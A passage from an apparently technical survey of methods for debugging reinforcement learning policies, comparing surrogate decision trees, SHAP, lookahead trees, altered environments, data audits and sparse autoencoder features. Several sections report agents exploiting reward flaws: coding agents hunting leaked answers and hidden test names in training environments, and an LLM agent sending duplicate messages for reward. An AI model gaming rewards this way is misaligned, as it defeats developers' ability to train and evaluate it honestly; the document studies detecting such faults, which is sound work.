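A surrogate can only describe a network in terms of the surrogate's own inputs, so its rules are hard to interpret when those inputs mean nothing to a person. This happens with the Atari trees in *ReShap*. A neural network compresses each set of four game images into 16 numbers, and the tree splits on these. One path in the Ms. Pac-Man tree checks whether feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, then chooses action 7. The researchers asked a language model to explain this path in terms a person could follow, but its explanation only restated the conditions. *ReShap* acknowledges the loss of meaning and proposes using models that connect images with language to obtain better features. In the landing task, by contrast, the inputs are quantities such as height and speed, and a reader can see at once that the trees rely on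 the speed of descent.

Designing the inputs by hand restores their meaning but adds the designer's assumptions. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained decision trees to copy networks that control teams of five to seven simulated drones. Trees that used the 14 raw observations, such as position and velocity, reached a fidelity of 78.2%. Trees that used 50 designed features, including the distance to the nearest target and the messages from neighbours, reached 97.9%. Some of these features summarise the past, such as the reward over the last five steps. A split on recent reward could falsely suggest that the network uses the reward, which the paper does not list among the drone's observations. If the network used something that none of the 50 features expressed, the trees could show it only through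 a feature correlated with it.

Memory creates a gap of the same kind. Suppose the video player's network remembered earlier interruptions. In 100 moments with identical current inputs, the player requests 750 kilobits per second in the 60 that followed an interruption and 1,850 in the other 40. A tree given only the current inputs must choose the same rate in all 100, so it can match at most 60 of these decisions. An analyst can look for such gaps by searching the data for nearly identical inputs with different outputs. If there are many such cases, the tree needs more inputs, such as the time since the last interruption.

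Low fidelity can reveal that a surrogate lacks an input the network uses, but a surrogate can also have high fidelity without that input. For example, if a Pong network relies on the position of the opponent's paddle, a tree given only the ball's position could still match the network closely, because the paddle follows the ball.

### Faults in the value estimates

A tree fitted to actions doesn't model the network's reward predictions, so it would not reveal the leaked length of stay in the earlier example.

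The grid controller's 199-node tree could not show that the controller had learned from poor reward predictions. The training method uses a second network to predict future reward, and these predictions help determine which actions training reinforces. By the end of training, they explained only about 15% of the variation in reward. Dmitruka and Freivalds learned this from the training records and concluded that the controller might not be fully optimised. The low figure does not indicate a leak, and it may partly reflect how unpredictable the grid is.

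Faulty values can also damage the surrogate. Suppose a treatment network's input includes a leaked entry showing which patients later died. For those patients, the network predicts almost no reward for any action, so the gap between its best and worst actions is close to zero. VIPER samples states in proportion to this gap and would therefore almost never select these patients. The tree's training data would then contain few of the cases in which the leak is easiest to see.

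To guard against this, an analyst can fit a second tree to the predicted values, using uniform sampling, and compare the predictions for the patients in each leaf with their actual outcomes. The comparison is rough because hospital records show outcomes under the doctors' treatments, not the policy's. Even so, if the network can predict on the first day, with near certainty, which patients will die, its data probably contain leaked information about the outcome.

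### How large a policy a tree can describe

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of the recent comparisons in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They copied reinforcement learning networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, including trees of 4 to 128 nodes, linear models and very small networks. They measured readability without recruiting readers by translating each policy into plain Python and recording its length and the time it took to choose an action. Fairly readable policies could solve Pong, which has 20 inputs, and could make the simulated two-legged robot in HalfCheetah run, a task with 17 inputs. None solved Seaquest, which has 180. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how readable a successful policy could be.

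In that study, "solved" means reaching a fixed score, which can be far below the network's. The threshold for HalfCheetah was 3,000. Ringer and Tokic used a tree of up to 1,024 leaves to copy a network that scored 8,898 on this task. The tree scored 5,023, which is above the threshold but only 56% of the network's score. Their trees reached 46% of the network's score on a walking robot and 98% on the much simpler task of balancing a pole.

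On harder tasks, a tree that agrees closely with its network tends to be too large for anyone to read in full. The drone trees had about 1,800 internal nodes per drone at a depth of 15 layers and 4,200 at a depth of 20. Farooq and Iqbal could use trees this large because they gave them to a program that checks safety properties automatically. Software can also list the inputs in such a tree, but a person looking for a strange rule would have to search through thousands of rules. The grid tree, with 199 nodes, is closer to readable, but it disagrees with its network in more than a fifth of states.

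All these policies are tiny compared with a language model trained with reinforcement learning to act as an agent. *ReShap* suggests, as future work, treating the user's prompt as the state and each token the model writes as an action. The main obstacle is that text has no fixed columns. The 500th token may be part of a file name in one prompt and part of an instruction in the next, so a split on "token 500" would have no consistent meaning.

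Suppose an analyst describes each step of a coding agent's work with named features, such as the last tool it used and whether a test had failed, and fits a tree that predicts the next tool. Suppose also that someone left a file of expected answers in the training environment, and the agent learned to open it. The tree could show that the file influenced the agent's choice of tool only if one of its features recorded whether such a file was present. An analyst who thought to add that feature would already suspect the leak.

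The nearest evidence comes from computer networking. Willinger and colleagues report that insights from Trustee helped show that recent models of network traffic are as vulnerable to shortcuts as older ones. The recent models are transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but they classify traffic rather than choose a series of actions, and an expert can look up what each part of a packet means. Willinger and colleagues also caution that a decision tree cannot be expected to imitate every complex model adequately.

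### What a clean tree is worth

Suppose half of all policies depend on a faulty input, and reading a surrogate tree exposes 60% of these faults with no false alarms. Finding nothing suspicious in the tree lowers the chance of a fault from 50% to 29%. If reading exposes only 20% of the faults, the chance falls only to 44%. Both detection rates are invented, and measuring the real one would require many policies with known faults. Until someone does that, an analyst cannot say how much a clean tree lowers the chance of a fault.

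One confirmed fault is enough to prove that a model has a problem, without further calculation. But a surrogate tree that shows no faults doesn't prove that the model has none, and Jacobs and colleagues note that proving this for an arbitrary model remains an unsolved problem.

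## How surrogates compare with other ways of debugging

A surrogate tree needs named inputs, a large set of states and a network that returns an output for each state. Many systems lack one of these, and some faults would not appear in a tree even if all three were available. Other debugging methods start from a single decision, the environment, the training data or the network's internal activity, and they miss different faults.

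### Feature attribution

Feature attribution gives each input a score for its influence on one decision. LIME did this for the video player's decisions, and a saliency map does it for the pixels of an image. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Here the inputs are the team and the network's output is what they earn. Let $v(C)$ be the output to expect when only the inputs in the set $C$ are known. Input $i$, out of a set $N$ of $n$ inputs, then gets the score

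$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr].$$

This is the change in the expected output when input $i$ becomes known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could become known. For the video player's 25 inputs, each score is a sum of almost 17 million terms, so software usually estimates it.

SHAP scores depend on how the software fills in unknown inputs. For example, the treatment policy treats a patient exactly when a leaked entry about later intensive care is yes, and ignores a bedside alarm that agrees with the entry in 99% of cases. Suppose the alarm and the entry are each yes for half the patients, and both are yes for the patient in question. One version of SHAP fills in unknown inputs with values that fit the known ones. Knowing only the alarm then raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.99, so the unused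 alarm scores 0.245 and the leaked entry 0.255. Another version fills in unknown inputs independently. It correctly gives the leaked entry 0.5 and the alarm 0, but it has to query the network on combinations of inputs that rarely occur, where a real network may behave erratically.

Even the first version has an advantage over a tree here. A tree may split only on the alarm and hide the leak, while SHAP divides the credit and shows both inputs.

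In the netUnicorn study of password-guessing attacks, attribution and the surrogate tree agreed. Beltiukov and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP to 100 randomly chosen inputs, and both methods ranked the time-to-live counter first every time. The researchers called this "necessary but not sufficient" to establish a shortcut. A sound classifier could also have one input that matters most in every case. The tree also showed the rule, a single threshold at 63 that separated almost all the attacks from the harmless traffic. An engineer could then ask why harmless traffic should fall on one side of that threshold.

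Local scores can also miss a fault if none of the cases examined are affected by it. If a leak affects one state in 100, a random sample of 100 states has a 37% chance of including no affected states.

A saliency map can be correct and still mislead. According to Blüml and colleagues, saliency maps for a trained Pong network highlight the ball and both paddles, which are the objects a good player would watch. A viewer would probably approve, but the network is using the opponent's paddle to work out the height of the ball. The map shows which pixels are influential but not how the network uses them, so the viewer has to guess. In an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, explanations did not lead people to reject faulty classifiers, which suggests that viewers often assume a network's reasoning is sound.

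A method called SILVER tries to turn local scores into a global explanation by building a surrogate from SHAP values. The original version handled only small problems with two actions. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* extends it to two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner, in these steps:

1. Record 1,000 games, and compress the images into 16 numbers per state.
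2. Compute the 16 SHAP scores for each state.
3. Sort the states into as many groups as there are actions, so that states with similar scores are together.
4. For each pair of groups, find a state whose scores lie about halfway between them, and look up the network's action there.
5. Fit a tree or a regression to these halfway states.

Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which form 36 pairs, so the surrogate learns from 36 states. RoadRunner has 18 actions and 153 pairs. All these states lie between groups, where the network may be close to switching actions, and they provide little information about its ordinary decisions. One surrogate for Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression, chose the same action as its network in 82.9% of states but still played badly. The 16 numbers also have no readable meaning. An analyst who wants to find a faulty input would do better to fit a tree directly to thousands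 of the network's decisions, using named inputs, and keep SHAP as a separate check.

### Lookahead trees

Attribution covers the reasons for a decision but not its consequences. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) presents SPOT, a method that shows these consequences in a tree that branches on actions instead of inputs. SPOT samples 100 actions from the policy at the current state and simulates one step for each distinct action. It then repeats the process from every new state to a depth of three. Each branch shows how often the policy chose that action, and each node can show the reward and the predicted value.

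One test of SPOT used a network trained by reinforcement learning to control the traffic lights at a simulated crossroads. The network chooses one of four light phases every five seconds. SPOT's tree covers the next three choices, or 15 seconds, and needs at most 84 simulated steps. In the test, a stationary car blocked one lane beyond the sensors' range, and a queue built up that the network could not detect. Ten seconds after the blockage began, SHAP listed the inputs behind the network's choice, which looked reasonable. SPOT predicted less waiting under a different phase and advised the operator to intervene.

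Gozlan and Goldman illustrate this single scenario with two decisions. They report no matching run without the blocked lane, so SPOT might have given the same advice even if the lane had been clear. They also acknowledge that SPOT does not detect the blockage, since the sensors show light traffic in that lane at every depth of the tree. Any effect of the blockage on the forecast must have come from the simulator, which already contained the stationary car. At a real crossroads, someone would have to add the car to the simulator. A study with human operators is still to come.

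For the same reason, lookahead is a poor way to find leaks. In the video player with the indexing error, the faulty simulator would give the network the upcoming data rate at every simulated step, so the tree would show excellent results. Lookahead is more useful for finding the decision at which a run went wrong.

### Altered environments

Changing the environment tests a network's behaviour without explaining how the network decides. Blüml and colleagues tested several kinds of reinforcement learning system on about 30 altered versions of 17 Atari games, and every kind did worse overall than on the original games. The researchers subtracted the score from random play before comparing results, because even a random player scores more in an easier game.

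IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep learning methods, still averaged above expert human players across the altered games, despite large drops in score. An engineer who saw only that average would have no reason to suspect a shortcut, so engineers have to compare the network's score in each altered game with its score in the original.

Comparing different kinds of policy partly shows why they fail. Policies that receive the positions of objects instead of pixels coped with changes of colour, but most still did much worse when the gameplay changed, so their remaining weakness is in how they use the objects rather than how they recognise them. SCoBots, which apply decision trees to object positions, did best. Their performance fell by less than 30% in nine of the 15 games that people also played, and by about 20% overall.

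These tests find only the shortcuts that their designers think to test for. The collection contains more than 224 alterations of 33 games, and each one requires its designer to find the right place in the game's memory. To make the Pong opponent stand still, for example, Blüml and colleagues located the value for the ball's horizontal speed and froze the opponent whenever the ball was moving towards the player. A surrogate tree can help by suggesting which alteration to build. Blüml and colleagues also warn that developers may tune their systems to the published alterations, and passing the tests would then mean much less.

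### Data audits and automatic detectors

An audit of the data can find a leak before any network exists, whether or not a network would use it. Audits matter most for systems that a tree cannot describe, such as language-model agents. A coding agent, for example, could realistically find the expected answers in its training environment. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports on a reinforcement learning run in which the developers merged 305 fixes into 114 collections of training environments. Some of the public environments leaked the answer. One included the names of hidden tests in its feedback, another exposed the official fix in the project's stored history, and a third left model solutions on a separate branch inside the agent's workspace. Others were broken, with empty task descriptions or missing programs.

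The developers had audited the environments before training, but they describe the training run as the real test, because increasingly capable agents were then searching for reward. They kept auditing throughout the run, using records of what the agents did. An audit before training can therefore miss problems even when a team knows what to look for.

Part of an audit can run automatically. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, present BiasSeeker, which screens data for classifiers of encrypted network traffic. It measures how closely each field in a packet is associated with the label and ranks the fields. A person then inspects the highest-ranked ones. The measure is adjusted mutual information,

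$$\text{AMI}(X,Y) = \frac{I(X;Y) - \mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}{\max\{H(X), H(Y)\} - \mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}.$$

Here $I(X;Y)$ is how much knowing the field $X$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$, $H$ is the uncertainty in each of them alone, and $\mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]$ is the expected value of $I(X;Y)$ when the labels are shuffled. The adjustment matters for fields with many different values. For example, a serial number unique to each row determines the label exactly, so its unadjusted score is as high as possible. Shuffling the labels would not change that score, so its adjusted score is zero.

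Across 19 public data sets, internet addresses and port numbers consistently ranked near the top. When Wang and colleagues replaced them with zeros, a neural network's accuracy fell from 0.39 to 0.29 on a data set with ten kinds of ransomware. On five other data sets it fell by only one to five percentage points, perhaps because other fields carried the same information. A high rank is therefore a reason to investigate a field, but it does not show how much a network depends on it.

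BiasSeeker can also compare a field's values in two data sets. The TCP window size, the second shortcut in the netUnicorn study, differed greatly between a fast, stable network and a slow, unreliable one. Its divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ, was 2.36, compared with 0.06 for the length of the data in each packet. This comparison might have flagged the window size before anyone trained a classifier.

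The comparison works only for correlations that differ between the data sets. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that come from how people collect the data from those that exist in the world. If a photographer's signature appears only on pictures of waterbirds, that correlation comes from how the pictures were collected, and a second collection would expose it. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so the correlation between waterbirds and water would appear in both collections.

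Ranking fields by their association with the label can miss shortcuts. Wang and colleagues argue that any field a model uses as a shortcut must have some association with the label, and so should rank near the top. But a weak association may rank low, and two fields can determine the label together even if neither is associated with it alone. For example, the label might be yes exactly when two fair coin tosses differ. CART also has trouble with such pairs because it considers one input at a time.

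An analyst could adapt the screen to offline reinforcement learning by ranking the columns by their association with the recorded action and, separately, with the patient's final outcome. The previous action would probably top the first list whether or not it was a problem. A column near the top of the second list would be a good candidate for a leak if it should not predict the outcome so well. In both cases a person has to make the final judgement, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge for their own tool.

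### Inspecting internal features

Researchers with access to a network's weights can study its activations, the numbers its layers compute as they turn input into output. One tool is a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen variable, such as whether a robot is holding a bowl, from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

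Another tool is the sparse autoencoder, which looks for such quantities without labels. It is a second network that rewrites each list of activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly direction $i$ is active. The first term rewards accuracy and the second keeps most directions inactive. A single activation usually mixes several quantities, and researchers hope that each direction will represent only one.

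Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, applied this to three policies that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. They do not describe these policies as trained by reinforcement learning. They first fixed a list of concepts, such as "gripper near the bowl" and "gripper closing next". They named a direction after a concept only if the concept was nearly always true when the direction was active, and they rechecked the names on new runs. If a gripper closes too soon, an observer cannot tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close early. If the "gripper closing next" direction was active and the "gripper near the bowl" direction was not, that would suggest the policy decided to close early.

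An alarm based on the named directions detected failures well. On one policy, it caught 99% of failures and gave false alarms in 3% of successful runs. An alarm that used all the activations, without names, caught 95% and gave false alarms in 6%. Diagnosing the failures was much harder. On another policy, OpenVLA, a language model given the record of named directions correctly identified the type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the list of concepts, which did not distinguish all the types. A leaked or spurious input would also be hard to diagnose if its concept were missing from the list.

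They also tested whether the policies use these directions to choose actions, by holding one direction at a high value while the robot moved. For OpenVLA, this produced the expected movement for 12 of 14 motion concepts. For another policy, it reliably had the opposite effect. Activating the direction named for movement along one axis reduced the share of steps in which the robot moved that way from 36% to 6%. So a direction can accurately predict an action and still push the policy away from it, and only an intervention reveals this.

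*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to study a language-model agent during reinforcement learning. The agent earned 0.02 points for each message it sent in certain phases of the task, and one feature showed that it had begun to send duplicates. While looking into this, the researchers noticed that it was also writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A second feature tracked the diary entries. The fault was in the reward rather than an input, and a habit that the reward encouraged had spread to a similar action. Simple text searches confirmed both trends and were enough to measure the habit once the researchers knew what to look for.

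Similar tools can examine the reward itself. *IR³* (2026) proposes reconstructing the reward that a policy seems to optimize, then using a sparse autoencoder to express it as a weighted sum of readable features. For instance, a large positive weight on answer length would suggest that the policy gains reward by writing more.

### Training a readable policy from the start

If the readable model is itself the policy, there is no separate network for it to misdescribe. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues more generally that developers should use models people can read, such as decision trees or linear models, rather than train an opaque model and explain it afterwards. The maize example supports her argument, because the program copied every recorded decision and still described the wrong rule.

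Willinger and colleagues agree with much of Rudin's reasoning but think it too strict for networking. For many problems in their field, even experts cannot agree on which inputs a model should use. They therefore want developers to start with a wide choice of models, including neural networks, and to check the result with a surrogate. They add that a tree guided by a trained network often avoids the usual trade-off between size and accuracy.

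Their reply is strongest for raw data, such as the 4,480 packet bits in the nPrint classifier, where a useful input may be a combination of bits that nobody has named. It is weaker for a policy with a few dozen meaningful columns, because a tree can take all of them as inputs and experts can debate its splits afterwards.

Readable models also learn shortcuts. The additive models that Chen and colleagues trained on hospital records picked up on the filled-in values, and Blüml and colleagues note that Pong players built from symbolic rules learned to follow the opponent, just as neural networks did. Their advantage is that the fault is visible in the model that will actually make the decisions.

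In reinforcement learning, decision trees are hard to train directly on reward. *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) examines a method from 2021 that turns building a tree into a decision problem. The learner starts each decision with no information about the current state. It can either test an input, such as whether it is at most 1, or take an action in the environment. A policy that depends only on the test results is a decision tree, and a fixed reward or penalty for each test controls how large a tree is worthwhile.

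One test used a grid of four cells with the goal in the bottom right. The best decision tree has one question, whether the agent is in the left column, and moves it right if so and down otherwise. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, found this tree in only 3% of training runs. It found the best policy in 50% of runs when it was given the agent's cell and did not have to produce a tree. Both rates cover many settings of the algorithm, including bad ones, which may be why it succeeded only half the time even on the easier task.

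Learning is difficult because all four cells look the same to the learner before its first question. Whatever it learns in one cell changes its estimates for the others, and how often it visits each cell depends on the policy it is still changing. In a broader set of runs, training usually ended with a tree that contained no questions and always repeated one action. But the algorithms consistently found the best tree for a classification problem, in which actions don't affect what comes next. The researchers recommend either copying a trained network or fixing the tree's shape in advance and training only its contents.

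The first of these options narrows the dispute between the two sides. A developer can train a network, copy it into a tree and deploy the tree, as with Metis's trees for the video player. The network is then used only to train the tree, so differences between the two no longer matter for understanding the deployed system. However, on harder tasks a tree small enough to read may perform much worse than the network.

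### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate tree | Named inputs, many states and the network's outputs | Which inputs go with which actions overall | Rare cases, and inputs that have a close stand-in |
| LIME, SHAP and saliency maps | Individual decisions and the network's outputs, or its gradients for some maps | Which inputs influenced one decision | The rule behind the decision, and cases outside the sample |
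| Lookahead tree | A simulator and the policy's action probabilities or Q-values | Where a choice is likely to lead | The input responsible, and faults in the simulator |
| Altered environment | Control over the environment | A loss of performance when a suspected cue changes | Shortcuts that nobody thinks to break |
| Data audit or automatic detector | The raw data, and preferably the code | Suspicious columns, including ones no network uses | Whether a particular network depends on them |
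| Internal features | The network's weights | What the network represents, even with images or text as input | Concepts that nobody has named |
| Readable policy | A task that a small model can handle | The rule that will make the decisions | Whether the inputs in the rule are legitimate |

An analyst who suspects a leak should start with the data, even if a surrogate tree shows no sign of one. If there are too many columns to trace through the code, an automatic detector or a tree can help decide which to check first.

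If an analyst suspects that the agent uses a particular input as a shortcut, the best first test is to change that input in the environment, provided this can be done without making the task harder. With only recorded data, the analyst has to use the single-action comparison instead. If the suspicion is vaguer, for instance because a score seems too good, it is better to start by fitting a surrogate tree to all the inputs. SHAP scores for a varied set of states can then reveal inputs that the tree replaced with correlated ones.

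After an unexplained failure, the analyst should first replay the run and find the decision that caused the trouble, which may have come well before the visible failure. A lookahead tree suits this task if a simulator can reproduce the situation. LIME or SHAP can then show which inputs drove that decision, and internal features are worth trying if the inputs are images or text. If those inputs all look reasonable, the analyst should check whether the network lacked information it needed. The traffic-light network had no sensor that reached the hidden queue, so ranking its inputs could not have revealed the queue.
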